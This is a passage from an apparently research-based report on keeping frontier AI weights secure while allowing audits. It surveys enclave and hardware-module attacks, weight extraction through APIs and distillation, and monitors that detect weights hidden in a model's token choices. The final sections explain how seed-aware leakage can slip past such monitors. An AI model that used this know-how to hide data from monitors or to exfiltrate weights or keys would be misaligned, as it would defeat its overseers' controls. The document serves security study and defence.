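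The figures are better for judging this gap than for ranking the systems. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable published results. Figures can differ even for a single system. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) quotes about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, while the review gives 832 seconds, or about 14 minutes.

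An evaluator who wanted a thousand 500-token answers would need half a million tokens. PUMA would take about 2.6 years to generate them one after another, with a model far smaller than today's best. SIGMA would take 220 days and use up about 210 petabytes of keys. More servers could share the work but would not reduce the total amount of computation.

Enclaves slow models down far less than secure multiparty computation does. In *Fortify Your Foundations*, Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 10 percent for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Several of them work for Intel, which makes the enclaves they tested, but even a large error would leave enclaves far faster. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls enclaves the only pragmatic way to protect language-model inference at present.

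### Computing on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a single computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The decrypted result matches what the computer would get from the original numbers, apart from small errors in the approximate scheme that language-model systems mostly use. Because the server computes alone, it avoids the constant messages that multiparty computation requires. However, each operation adds noise to the encrypted number, and the server must regularly run a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping to continue. The server can only add and multiply, so engineers also have to replace the model's non-linear steps with polynomials.

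Researchers have recently made this much faster. *Cerium* (2025) reports the first run of a whole prompt through Meta's Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with 43 seconds to the first token. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt on one H100 GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on the same type of GPU and 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs of another type. It cites 20 seconds for a hand-tuned rival system. All these times are for processing a prompt, and a long answer requires further computation for every token.

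However, these systems encrypt the prompt and leave the weights unencrypted on the server. Fan and colleagues say that they do not protect the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes a second arrangement, with encrypted weights on the server. It would be slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one. It also leaves someone in control of the weights. If the answers and the weights are encrypted under the same key, whoever can decrypt an answer can also decrypt the weights.

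### Splitting only the decryption key

Secret sharing is far more practical for the key than for the model, because splitting a 32-byte key takes almost no computation, however large the model is. Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that splits a key so that any group of holders of a chosen size can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, say 15, and adds it to the key once for the first holder, twice for the second and three times for the third. They receive 22, 37 and 52. The arithmetic is modulo a prime such as 101, which doesn't change these numbers because they are all smaller than 101. The first two holders can subtract 22 from 37 to get 15, then subtract 15 from 22 to get 7. One holder's number alone is consistent with any key. The method works because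 the three numbers lie on a straight line, which two points determine. Using a curve of higher degree, the owner can require three or more holders to recover the key.

In the enclave designs described earlier, the owner could split the master key this way so that no single administrator could release the weights. If the holders reassembled the key on an ordinary computer, an intruder could copy it. Some encryption schemes avoid this risk by letting each holder compute part of the decryption, so the full master key never exists in one place.

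Splitting the key controls who can authorise decryption but, like an HSM, doesn't protect the weights once the enclave has decrypted them. Key holders can also still collude, and three executives who report to the same chief executive are not fully independent of one another. Requiring more holders makes collusion harder but makes the key easier to lose. If too many shares are lost and no other copy exists, the model can't be recovered.

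### Whether researchers can study a model this way

Researchers have already fine-tuned models on shares. *SecP-Tuning* reports that ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, took roughly ten minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic per training step. These two figures are hard to reconcile, since the 3-gigabit network it describes would need over 40 minutes to carry that much data. Computing gradients and updating the weights took 73 percent of the time. At ten minutes a step, a short run of a thousand steps would take about a week. Training a frontier model on shares from the beginning, so that nobody ever had the complete weights, is therefore far from practical.

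The system's own method is about 12 times faster because it avoids gradients. It doesn't change the model's weights, but searches for a better prompt by trial and error, while the owner of the training data computes the scores unencrypted. This may suit a hospital that wants to adapt a model, but it gives an interpretability researcher no gradients to study. *PriFFT* (2025) also fine-tunes on shares and aims to hide the model's parameters from the participants.

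Recording activations should be technically simple. After every layer, PUMA's servers hold shares of that layer's output, which they could combine to reveal the activations. But activations help an observer work out the weights, as the genomic example showed, so revealing the activations would leak some of what the servers protect.

Some tools could avoid this. A linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies activations by known coefficients and sums the results, uses only operations that are efficient on shares. The servers could compute its score and reveal nothing else. Steering a model by adding a known vector to its activations would also be efficient, since one holder can add the vector to its share. Both follow from the arithmetic, but there seem to be no published trials of either on a language model under multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption.

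The closest experiment used scrambling instead of cryptography. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter model on text whose token numbers they had secretly shuffled, and applied three standard interpretability methods. The activation patterns inside the attention heads, which move information between tokens, changed so much that the researchers could no longer trace the details of a prompt. The broad path of the computation through the layers stayed the same. The paper leaves combining interpretability with cryptographic protection to future work.

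An auditor would also have to check that the protected model behaves like the original. Of the systems in Das and colleagues' review, 40 approximate the model's calculations and 14 modify the model itself. The approximation can be very close. For the final internal values of Llama-3-8B, You and colleagues report a relative error of 0.00035. It is less clear whether an error of that size could affect a delicate measurement in a middle layer. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists auditing and legal verification among the promising uses of these techniques, but the non-profit OpenMined used enclaves when it tried out private evaluations of AI models.

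## Attacks that have broken enclaves and key modules in the laboratory

Enclaves are fast enough for large language models, but since 2024 university researchers have repeatedly broken the CPU enclaves that Intel and AMD sell for cloud servers, sometimes with equipment costing less than $200. They mostly recovered keys or read memory on their own test machines. The attacks still matter for weights because NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on the CPU enclave, and a thief who has the encrypted weight file needs only its key to read it.

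Some of the attacks require physical access to the server, while others require only control of its software. Intel and AMD do not promise that their enclaves will stop physical attacks.

### Physical attacks on a server's memory

The memory bus, the wires between a server's processor and its memory modules, should carry an enclave's data only in encrypted form. The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module to record or alter the traffic.

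Researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University disclosed an attack called Battering RAM in September 2025. Their interposer cost about $50 and worked only on DDR4, an older type of server memory. It can stay inactive in a server until the attacker switches it on, and then redirect protected memory addresses. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the researchers could read and write memory protected by SGX, Intel's enclave technology for single programs, and that they broke attestation on fully patched AMD machines with SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's SEV.

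Battering RAM requires only brief access to the machine, which KU Leuven says an attacker could get through data-centre maintenance staff, for example. In 2024, some of the same researchers broke AMD's protection with BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment. The chip makers responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but the researchers say no software or firmware update can stop Battering RAM.

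WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads traffic on the memory bus. Its interposer also works on DDR4, and the researchers built it from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they extracted an SGX server's attestation key within 45 minutes. Anyone with that key can forge attestations for enclaves that do not exist. The researchers used forged attestations to get encryption keys from Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that rely on SGX to keep data private, and could then decrypt data across each network.

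### TEE.fail and forged attestations

Much the same group then moved to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for monitoring a memory bus at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated second-hand measuring instruments. It could monitor only one of the server's many memory channels, but the researchers compensated by using their control of the operating system.

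The most valuable key the researchers extracted was one that certifies a machine's attestation keys. They took it from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. With it, they could sign reports for either SGX or TDX, Intel's technology for whole virtual machines, even though the software was running outside an enclave and could be on any computer.

Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a tool for running code notebooks and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. This did not require breaking into a GPU because, as the researchers told SecurityWeek for *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, NVIDIA's scheme relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine.

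AMD's newest server chips were also vulnerable. They include ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading even the encrypted form of an enclave's memory, but does not stop a device on the memory bus from doing so. Chuang and colleagues used such a device to extract signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine.

Better protection for the attestation keys would not be enough on its own. In another test, the researchers extracted a secret key directly from an enclave belonging to the Secret network, without attacking the attestation system. That gave them the master key that all the network's validators share.

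An attacker could use a forged report to satisfy a key service's policy and obtain a model's key, much as forged reports were used to obtain the keys of Phala and Secret. The published experiments did not test this against an AI developer's key service, and a careful model owner can add checks that a forged report would fail.

### Encryption that repeats itself

These listening attacks work because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same ciphertext. An observer cannot decrypt the ciphertext but can recognise it when it appears again. If a memory location can hold only "yes" or "no", an observer who has seen the ciphertext for each can read that location from then on. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the result as a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data when the data have few possible values. Cryptographic programs often handle such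 data in an order that depends on a secret key, so recognising the values can reveal the key.

*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) explains that AMD's encryption also depends on the memory address, so identical data produce identical ciphertext only when they are written to the same address. The paper also shows that a malicious host can weaken this protection by moving an enclave's encrypted pages around in memory.

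Weights are harder to recognise than keys in use. The cipher encrypts 16-byte blocks, each of which holds eight weights if a weight takes two bytes. A 128-bit block has far too many possible values for anyone to build a dictionary of them. Deterministic encryption therefore endangers weights mainly by exposing the keys that protect them.

Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could encrypt only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of their guarantees so that the server version could encrypt up to a terabyte. Intel can often repair a processor by updating its microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip, but it told Chuang and colleagues that no such update can change the memory encryption engine in existing processors. The researchers expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

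The WireTap paper suggested some partial remedies. Programs inside an enclave could mix enough random data into each encrypted block to prevent repetition, but every program that handles a secret would have to do this. Faster memory buses would also be harder to record, though that protection did not last long.

### Memory that is encrypted but out of date

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer that runs at the full speed of DDR5. Each one costs $159 in parts when built in a batch of ten, not counting development or assembly, and takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slowed-down bus, which made them easier to notice.

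DDRop exploits a different gap. The processor encrypts its memory but cannot check whether the data it reads back is current. The interposer drops some of the processor's writes, so the processor later reads an old value, which still decrypts correctly. Randomized encryption alone would not prevent this, because the old value would still be valid ciphertext.

The attack affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers read a victim virtual machine's private memory. They also switched a victim into debug mode, which let them copy its memory unencrypted, and then restored the original data so that the victim showed no sign of tampering. In another test, they gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and their machine passed attestation.

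The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the first two results apply only to TDX's default mode. Intel's optional stronger mode, which checks memory cryptographically, would block them but not the forged measurement. This exception is serious for weights because an attacker would need a false measurement to convince a key service.

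DDRop and TEE.fail both required physical access and control of the server's operating system or hypervisor, the software that runs its virtual machines. A technician with an interposer would therefore have to hack the host or work with someone who administers it. A company can make the attack harder by giving hardware access and host administration to different people, but the enclave is supposed to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host.

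### A hostile host without physical access

Confidential computing is meant to withstand a malicious hypervisor, but in 2026 several teams showed that an attacker who controls the hypervisor could defeat AMD's SEV-SNP without physical access to the machine.

A security co-processor on AMD's chips sets up memory protection and signs attestation reports. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found that a malicious host could misdirect this co-processor's memory traffic during start-up. The co-processor then operated as if the protection were in place, although an essential part of it was missing. The attacker could read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that starts the server. AMD's security model treats both as untrusted. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate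 of 100 percent (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*).

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that requires only control of the hypervisor. The attacker makes the co-processor work from outdated memory contents, and can then turn on debug mode in a virtual machine that has passed attestation. The attack also succeeded every time, whatever code the victim was running.

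Two more attacks followed in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) again interferes with the co-processor during start-up, this time using an add-in device such as a graphics card. *SKYFALL* recovers traces of protected data that remain in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Chips tested | What the researchers obtained | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
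| Fabricked | Hypervisor and UEFI | EPYC server chips | Read and write access to memory, forged attestation | Acknowledged the flaw and fixed it in firmware |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | Read and write access to memory | Accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, UEFI and an add-in device | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Read and write access to memory, forged attestation | Firmware dated August 2026, with platform firmware planned for December |
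| Skyfall | Hypervisor | EPYC server chips | Processor registers and a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated August 2026, with platform firmware planned for November |

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding turned on, but that the team tested only one chip. The researchers consider AMD's two previous generations potentially affected but had no set-up for testing them. For the Skyfall experiment, they changed the test machine's software so that it paused while the disk key was exposed. They say a real attacker could reach the same point without that change.

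*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another way to misuse the co-processor's access to memory. The Mior team says that its flaw is unrelated to Fabricked or to AMD's fix for it. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) attacks an unrelated part of AMD's processors, the circuit that tracks where a running program stores its temporary data. A company that installed every patch would still have been exposed to each of these attacks until the patch arrived. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026. Anyone who had discovered the flaw independently could have used it in the meantime, and a later patch does nothing about weights that somebody has already copied.

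The longer list of AMD flaws is weak evidence that Intel's TDX has fewer, because AMD publishes more documentation and source code, which helps researchers find flaws. Schlüter and colleagues began Fabricked by considering both companies, but dropped Intel because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. *Staleus* does say that its attack doesn't apply to TDX, which has no comparable co-processor.

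Researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google have also shown a leak in TDX. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) summarises their claim that a malicious host can infer sensitive data by observing how a confidential virtual machine uses shared parts of the processor. Intel replied that software inside the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines for resisting side channels. That makes whoever writes the inference program responsible for preventing the leak, and a program that runs a large model contains a great deal of code.

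AMD takes a similar view of some leaks. Its *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* classes as out of scope a group of methods that exploit the processor's tools for dividing up cache and memory bandwidth. In an attack called PowerHooK, researchers used software readings of power consumption to extract parts of an encryption key. AMD responded that they had found another way to exploit vulnerabilities it already knew about. So even the promise to withstand a malicious host has exceptions, and an owner of weights has to read the vendor's security model to find them.

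### Attacks aimed at the weights themselves

Few published attacks have targeted a neural network's weights directly, and they have worked on a small scale. *HyperTheft* (2024) attacked networks running inside CPU enclaves. A malicious host could watch how the enclave's encrypted memory changed while the network ran, though it could not decrypt that memory. The researchers used these changes to generate weights that made a copy behave much like the original. They did not recover the original weights, and the networks they attacked were far smaller than a frontier language model.

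Where a cloud company has turned on ciphertext hiding, it should prevent a host from collecting those observations in software. TEE.fail showed that someone with an interposer can still collect ciphertext from the bus. It is not known whether HyperTheft's method would work on such recordings from a large model. Most of a large model's computation happens on GPUs, whose memory is inside the chip's package, where the interposers in these experiments can't reach it.

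*Kraken* (2026) targeted a consumer GPU by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. The researchers placed a probe close to the chip and recovered parameters from computations on its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern AI. They also detected leakage from language models from about a metre away and through glass. This part was exploratory and did not yield a working copy of a model.

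This kind of attack is hard to extend to a frontier model because of the number of weights. At an illustrative rate of a thousand weights per second, recovering a trillion weights would take nearly 32 years. A large model's weights are also spread across many GPUs running side by side in a data centre, so an attacker would have to separate the signals and collect them from many chips. These obstacles don't rule out the theft of a short decryption key, which makes attacks on keys more worrying than attempts to recover the weights directly.

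### Hardware security modules and secure chips

Attackers might also target the master key, which many designs would keep in an HSM. In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of the security team Ledger Donjon presented an attack on an HSM from an unnamed manufacturer that supplies major banks and cloud companies. Flaws in the HSM's software let an attacker without a password take full control of it over a network and retrieve all its secrets, including cryptographic keys and administrators' credentials. The researchers could also install altered firmware containing a backdoor that survived later updates. The manufacturer published fixes after they reported the flaws.

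This attack went through the HSM's ordinary command interface, bypassing the casing that resists drills and probes. A developer that stores a master key in an HSM is relying on the quality of the device's software as well as its casing.

Other attacks have targeted keys generated by the secure chips in identity cards and login tokens. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library by the chip maker Infineon. The library generated RSA keys in a way that made it much easier to calculate the private key from the public key, without access to the device. The researchers estimated that breaking a common 2048-bit key would take at most about 141 years of one processor's time, which an attacker could spread over many rented machines for $20,000 to $40,000. Infineon corrected the library, but the owners of affected devices,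 including some 750,000 holders of Estonian identity cards, had to replace their keys.

EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published in 2024, also involved Infineon, whose cryptographic library contained the flaw. Roche extracted the secret signing key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in securely, by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The equipment cost about €11,000, and the attacker had to open the device and take measurements for a few minutes. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, during which products with the library passed about 80 high-level security evaluations. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had replaced the library in newer devices, but owners cannot update the firmware on older ones.

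Neither ROCA nor EUCLEAK would directly reveal a symmetric key, the type that normally encrypts a large file. But both can expose signing keys, which certificates, firmware updates and attestation reports all depend on. They also show that a product certified as tamper-resistant can contain a serious flaw for many years.

Researchers have also attacked the secret keys inside ordinary processors. In August 2024, a researcher affiliated with the company Positive Technologies announced that two keys on which SGX's security depends had been extracted from an Intel chip. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to the system, that it lacked the latest security updates and that its manufacturer had not configured it as Intel recommends. TEE.fail later obtained attestation keys from machines that had the latest security updates.

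### Whether the attacks would work on a frontier cluster

None of these experiments extracted a frontier model. The researchers attacked single servers or small devices that they controlled, and did not attack NVIDIA's rack-scale systems. In a working data centre, an attacker would also have to avoid guards, cameras and colleagues, keep the server running and get the stolen key out.

A cluster's scale can also help an attacker. A large developer may serve the same model from thousands of machines, and if they all receive the same decryption key, an attacker needs to break only one enclave. Equipment like DDRop's is cheap enough that cost will not deter anyone who can get to a server. The owner could limit the damage from a broken enclave by encrypting different parts of the weights under different keys and giving each server only the keys it needs.

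Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope. Intel said in its reply to TEE.fail that the research does not change this position. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In response to Battering RAM, Intel recommended that customers physically secure their machines and mentioned that a memory-encryption feature of some Xeon processors may offer additional protection.

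This position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company and trusts that company's guards. It helps much less against the people a lock on frontier weights is meant to keep out. Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers design server enclaves for data centres and leave physical security to the operator, but many customers buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator. If an AI developer runs its own data centre, its technicians are among the insiders the enclave would have to stop. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention people who tamper with memory modules during delivery, and governments that compel a company to give them access.

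The simplest defense against these attacks is to guard the site. A developer can require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server, and can inspect machines for added hardware when they arrive and after repairs. The attacks give developers good reason to keep such controls over people, even though enclaves are often expected to replace them.

Guards at a data centre cannot stop a forged attestation, because the attacker does not have to be there. Someone could extract an attestation key from a server they bought and use it to pose as a trustworthy machine anywhere in the world. The owner of the secrets can counter this by verifying that the enclave is running in a secure data centre, and by releasing secrets only to a list of individual processors known to be in safe places. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were introducing both checks after TEE.fail.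 A frontier developer could probably keep such a list more easily than a blockchain network can, since it already knows which machines it owns or rents. The people who maintain the list would have some power over who can obtain the weights, and would need the same supervision as those who administer the key service.

Checking an enclave's location is difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how a remote computer connects to an enclave. The usual protocol verifies the software but not the server's location, so an attacker can divert the connection. The remote computer checks a genuine enclave and then encrypts its data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Affected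 systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

Even a perfect list or location check would not stop an insider who works at the approved site. An interposer inside a listed server does not change the processor's identity or address, so the key service would still accept the machine.

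## What a model's outputs and internal measurements reveal about its weights

Even an enclave that is never breached has to send out answers, and those answers are computed from the weights. In published experiments on commercial language models, outsiders have used answers to recover only one layer of weights. They have had much more success copying what a model can do, which doesn't require its weights. Auditors often want more detailed measurements than customers get, and there is far less evidence about what those measurements reveal about the weights.

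### One layer of a production model

Before a language model chooses its next token, its final layer turns a list of perhaps a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list, called the model's width, gives outsiders a clue to the model's total size. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a customer could recover this layer through a public interface. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models. They recovered the whole final layer of ada and babbage for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the width but asked them not to publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the width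 at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

The copy matched the real layer only up to an unknown linear transformation, and that layer is a small part of the model. In a 70-billion-parameter model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the final layer holds about 1.5 percent of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to copy more than that one layer, because the rest of the model includes non-linear steps.

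OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack relied on log-probabilities and on "logit bias", a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider that still gave customers log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. The paper estimates that collecting enough outputs to remove much of the remaining uncertainty about the final layer would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. For a model of that size, the calculation would then take thousands of years, according to a rough extrapolation from small cases.

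More recent theory suggests that outputs alone may never identify all of a model's weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone who can freely query a simplified model with one attention head can recover its weights exactly. With several heads, as in real language models, different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, so no number of queries can show which set is the original without further assumptions. This gives developers limited protection against theft, because a different set of weights that behaves identically would be just as useful to a thief.

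### Copying abilities without weights

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has its own architecture, and training adjusts its weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. It can acquire the teacher's abilities while its weights remain quite different. Developers routinely do this with their own models. For example, Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate.

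Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured which outputs of a teacher model help a student model most. They made the teacher by training a small model on school mathematics, which raised its test score from 4.0 to 44.6 percent, and then used its outputs to train copies of the original model. Students that learned from the scores of only the most likely tokens acquired 12 percent of the gain. Students that learned from the scores of all tokens acquired 56 percent, and those that learned from the teacher's written solutions acquired 96 percent. Hiding scores protects the final layer but does little against distillation, because the text that every customer receives was the best training material.

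This experiment used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and one narrow skill, and the student started from the same point as the teacher. Frontier models may therefore be harder to copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) states that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than their teachers, although *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which the student outperformed its teacher.

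On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies claim the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024 (MeriTalk). The advisory also recognises distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander" (PC Gamer).

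If the agencies are right, these companies obtained valuable abilities without access to the weight files. An enclave would not have stopped them, because a model inside one would still have answered their queries. The defence is to check who the customers are and what they ask. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query may look plausible on its own, so a provider has to look for patterns across many of them. Spreading queries over many accounts makes those patterns harder to find. Fox News reports Anthropic's allegation that three of the companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

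### How much each kind of audit access reveals

Auditors may ask for log-probabilities, activations, gradients or the ability to fine-tune. The table ranks the first three by how much of a model they can expose, from most to least. It lists fine-tuning last because there is too little evidence to rank it.

| Access | What published work says it can reveal | Published bound on weight leakage |
|---|---|---|
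| Gradients | All the weights of a linear model, or a working equivalent of a small two-layer network | For those simple networks only |
| Activations throughout the model | Enough to reconstruct a model piece by piece | None found for large language models |
| Log-probabilities | Width and final layer | Cost estimates, but no general bound |
| Fine-tuning | Possibly details of the provider's tuning process | None found |

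A gradient can contain the weights directly. If a linear model computes 7*x* + 2*y*, its gradient with respect to the inputs is (7, 2), which are its two weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this to a two-layer network with *d* inputs and *h* units in its middle layer. Roughly *h* log *h* gradient queries, plus some ordinary outputs, are enough to build a network that behaves the same. With outputs alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to *d* times *h*. But each gradient contains *d* numbers, while this network's output is a single number, so a developer who wants to limit leakage should count the numbers released as well as the queries.

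Carlini and colleagues explain that methods of this kind don't scale to production language models, which are far larger and contain components the methods can't handle. Another obstacle is that customers can't obtain gradients or easily approximate them from text, though an auditor with white-box access could obtain them.

Activations can reveal a layer's weights when an observer sees both the layer's inputs and its outputs. If a matrix takes in 8,192 numbers, an observer can calculate all of its entries from its outputs for 8,192 linearly independent inputs. For this reason, the genomic-model paper discussed earlier did not claim to keep the weights confidential. Recording activations at a single layer should reveal much less, but there seems to be no published figure for how much activation data an auditor could safely take from a large model.

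The evidence is strongest for log-probabilities, because researchers have tested them on commercial models. Nie and colleagues also prove an exact limit on what an interface reveals if it shows only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Many complete sets of probabilities fit what the user sees, and the greatest distance between any two of them normally equals the total probability of the hidden tokens. In their test model, the top 20 tokens left an average of 17.6 percent of the probability for about 152,000 others. But this limit applies to one prediction at a time and doesn't show how much a user could learn about the weights from millions of predictions.

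Activations and scores can also expose what users typed or uploaded. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top scores in a model's final layer retained information about the input beyond what the user's question asked for. Giving an auditor activations or scores recorded from real conversations therefore puts users' privacy at risk, even if the weights are safe.

Fine-tuning gives an auditor no internal measurements, only a changed model to query. Carlini and colleagues suggest that changes in the final layer might reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. The risk also depends on how much control the auditor has. RAND warned that letting someone choose any loss function could allow them to extract the weights.

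Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. They place selected activations at the middle of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that the risks of many kinds of data are underexplored. A developer who refuses access to activations therefore has a plausible concern, but can't cite a measured risk for a frontier model.

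### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A model's answers can leak far more about its weights if an attacker controls the program that produces them. A model usually has several plausible next tokens, so a malicious server could encode pieces of the weights in its choice of tokens while the text still reads normally. An enclave would not prevent this if the program approved to run inside it were malicious.

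*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking which tokens the server picks. Software picks tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The provider records the seed, and a second, trusted server regenerates a random sample of the answers. With the same seed, it should pick the same tokens, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. To avoid detection, an attacker smuggling weights out in the answers has to hide the data within those differences.

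On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers report that this cuts the information an attacker can smuggle out to less than 0.5 percent, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would take over 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another.

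The protection depends on an honest second server, records that nobody can alter, and a choice of samples that the attacker can't predict. It also assumes that there are no side channels and that nobody steals the hardware. The second server needs the weights too, so the developer has another copy to guard.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that across four models, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one token that the second server did not reproduce. They turned Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 rule into an alarm that goes off at the first highly suspicious token. The alarm went off in nearly every honest series of 250 answers and missed all attackers who didn't know the seeds. This tested only one simple way to use the rule, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence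 over time.

The 2026 method adds up weak evidence across answers. It detected every simulated attacker who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. In theory, the chance of it ever raising one is below 1 percent, as long as the prompts, model and serving software stay the same as during calibration. Attackers who knew the seeds were harder to detect. On one model, an attack that leaked 0.03 bits per token went undetected for all 250 answers. Leaking a terabyte at that rate would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400, or roughly 30 answers of the length in the test. An enclave program that can read its own decryption key could therefore leak it long before this monitor detected the attack.

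Compression also helps a thief. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to little more than one bit per weight and restored most of its performance with further training. They estimate that attackers could shrink models by a factor of 16 to 100. If a sixteenfold reduction worked on a frontier model, the theft that takes 200 days in Rinberg and colleagues' example would take less than two weeks. A hardware cap on total output could slow the theft.

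### What auditors lose when developers limit access

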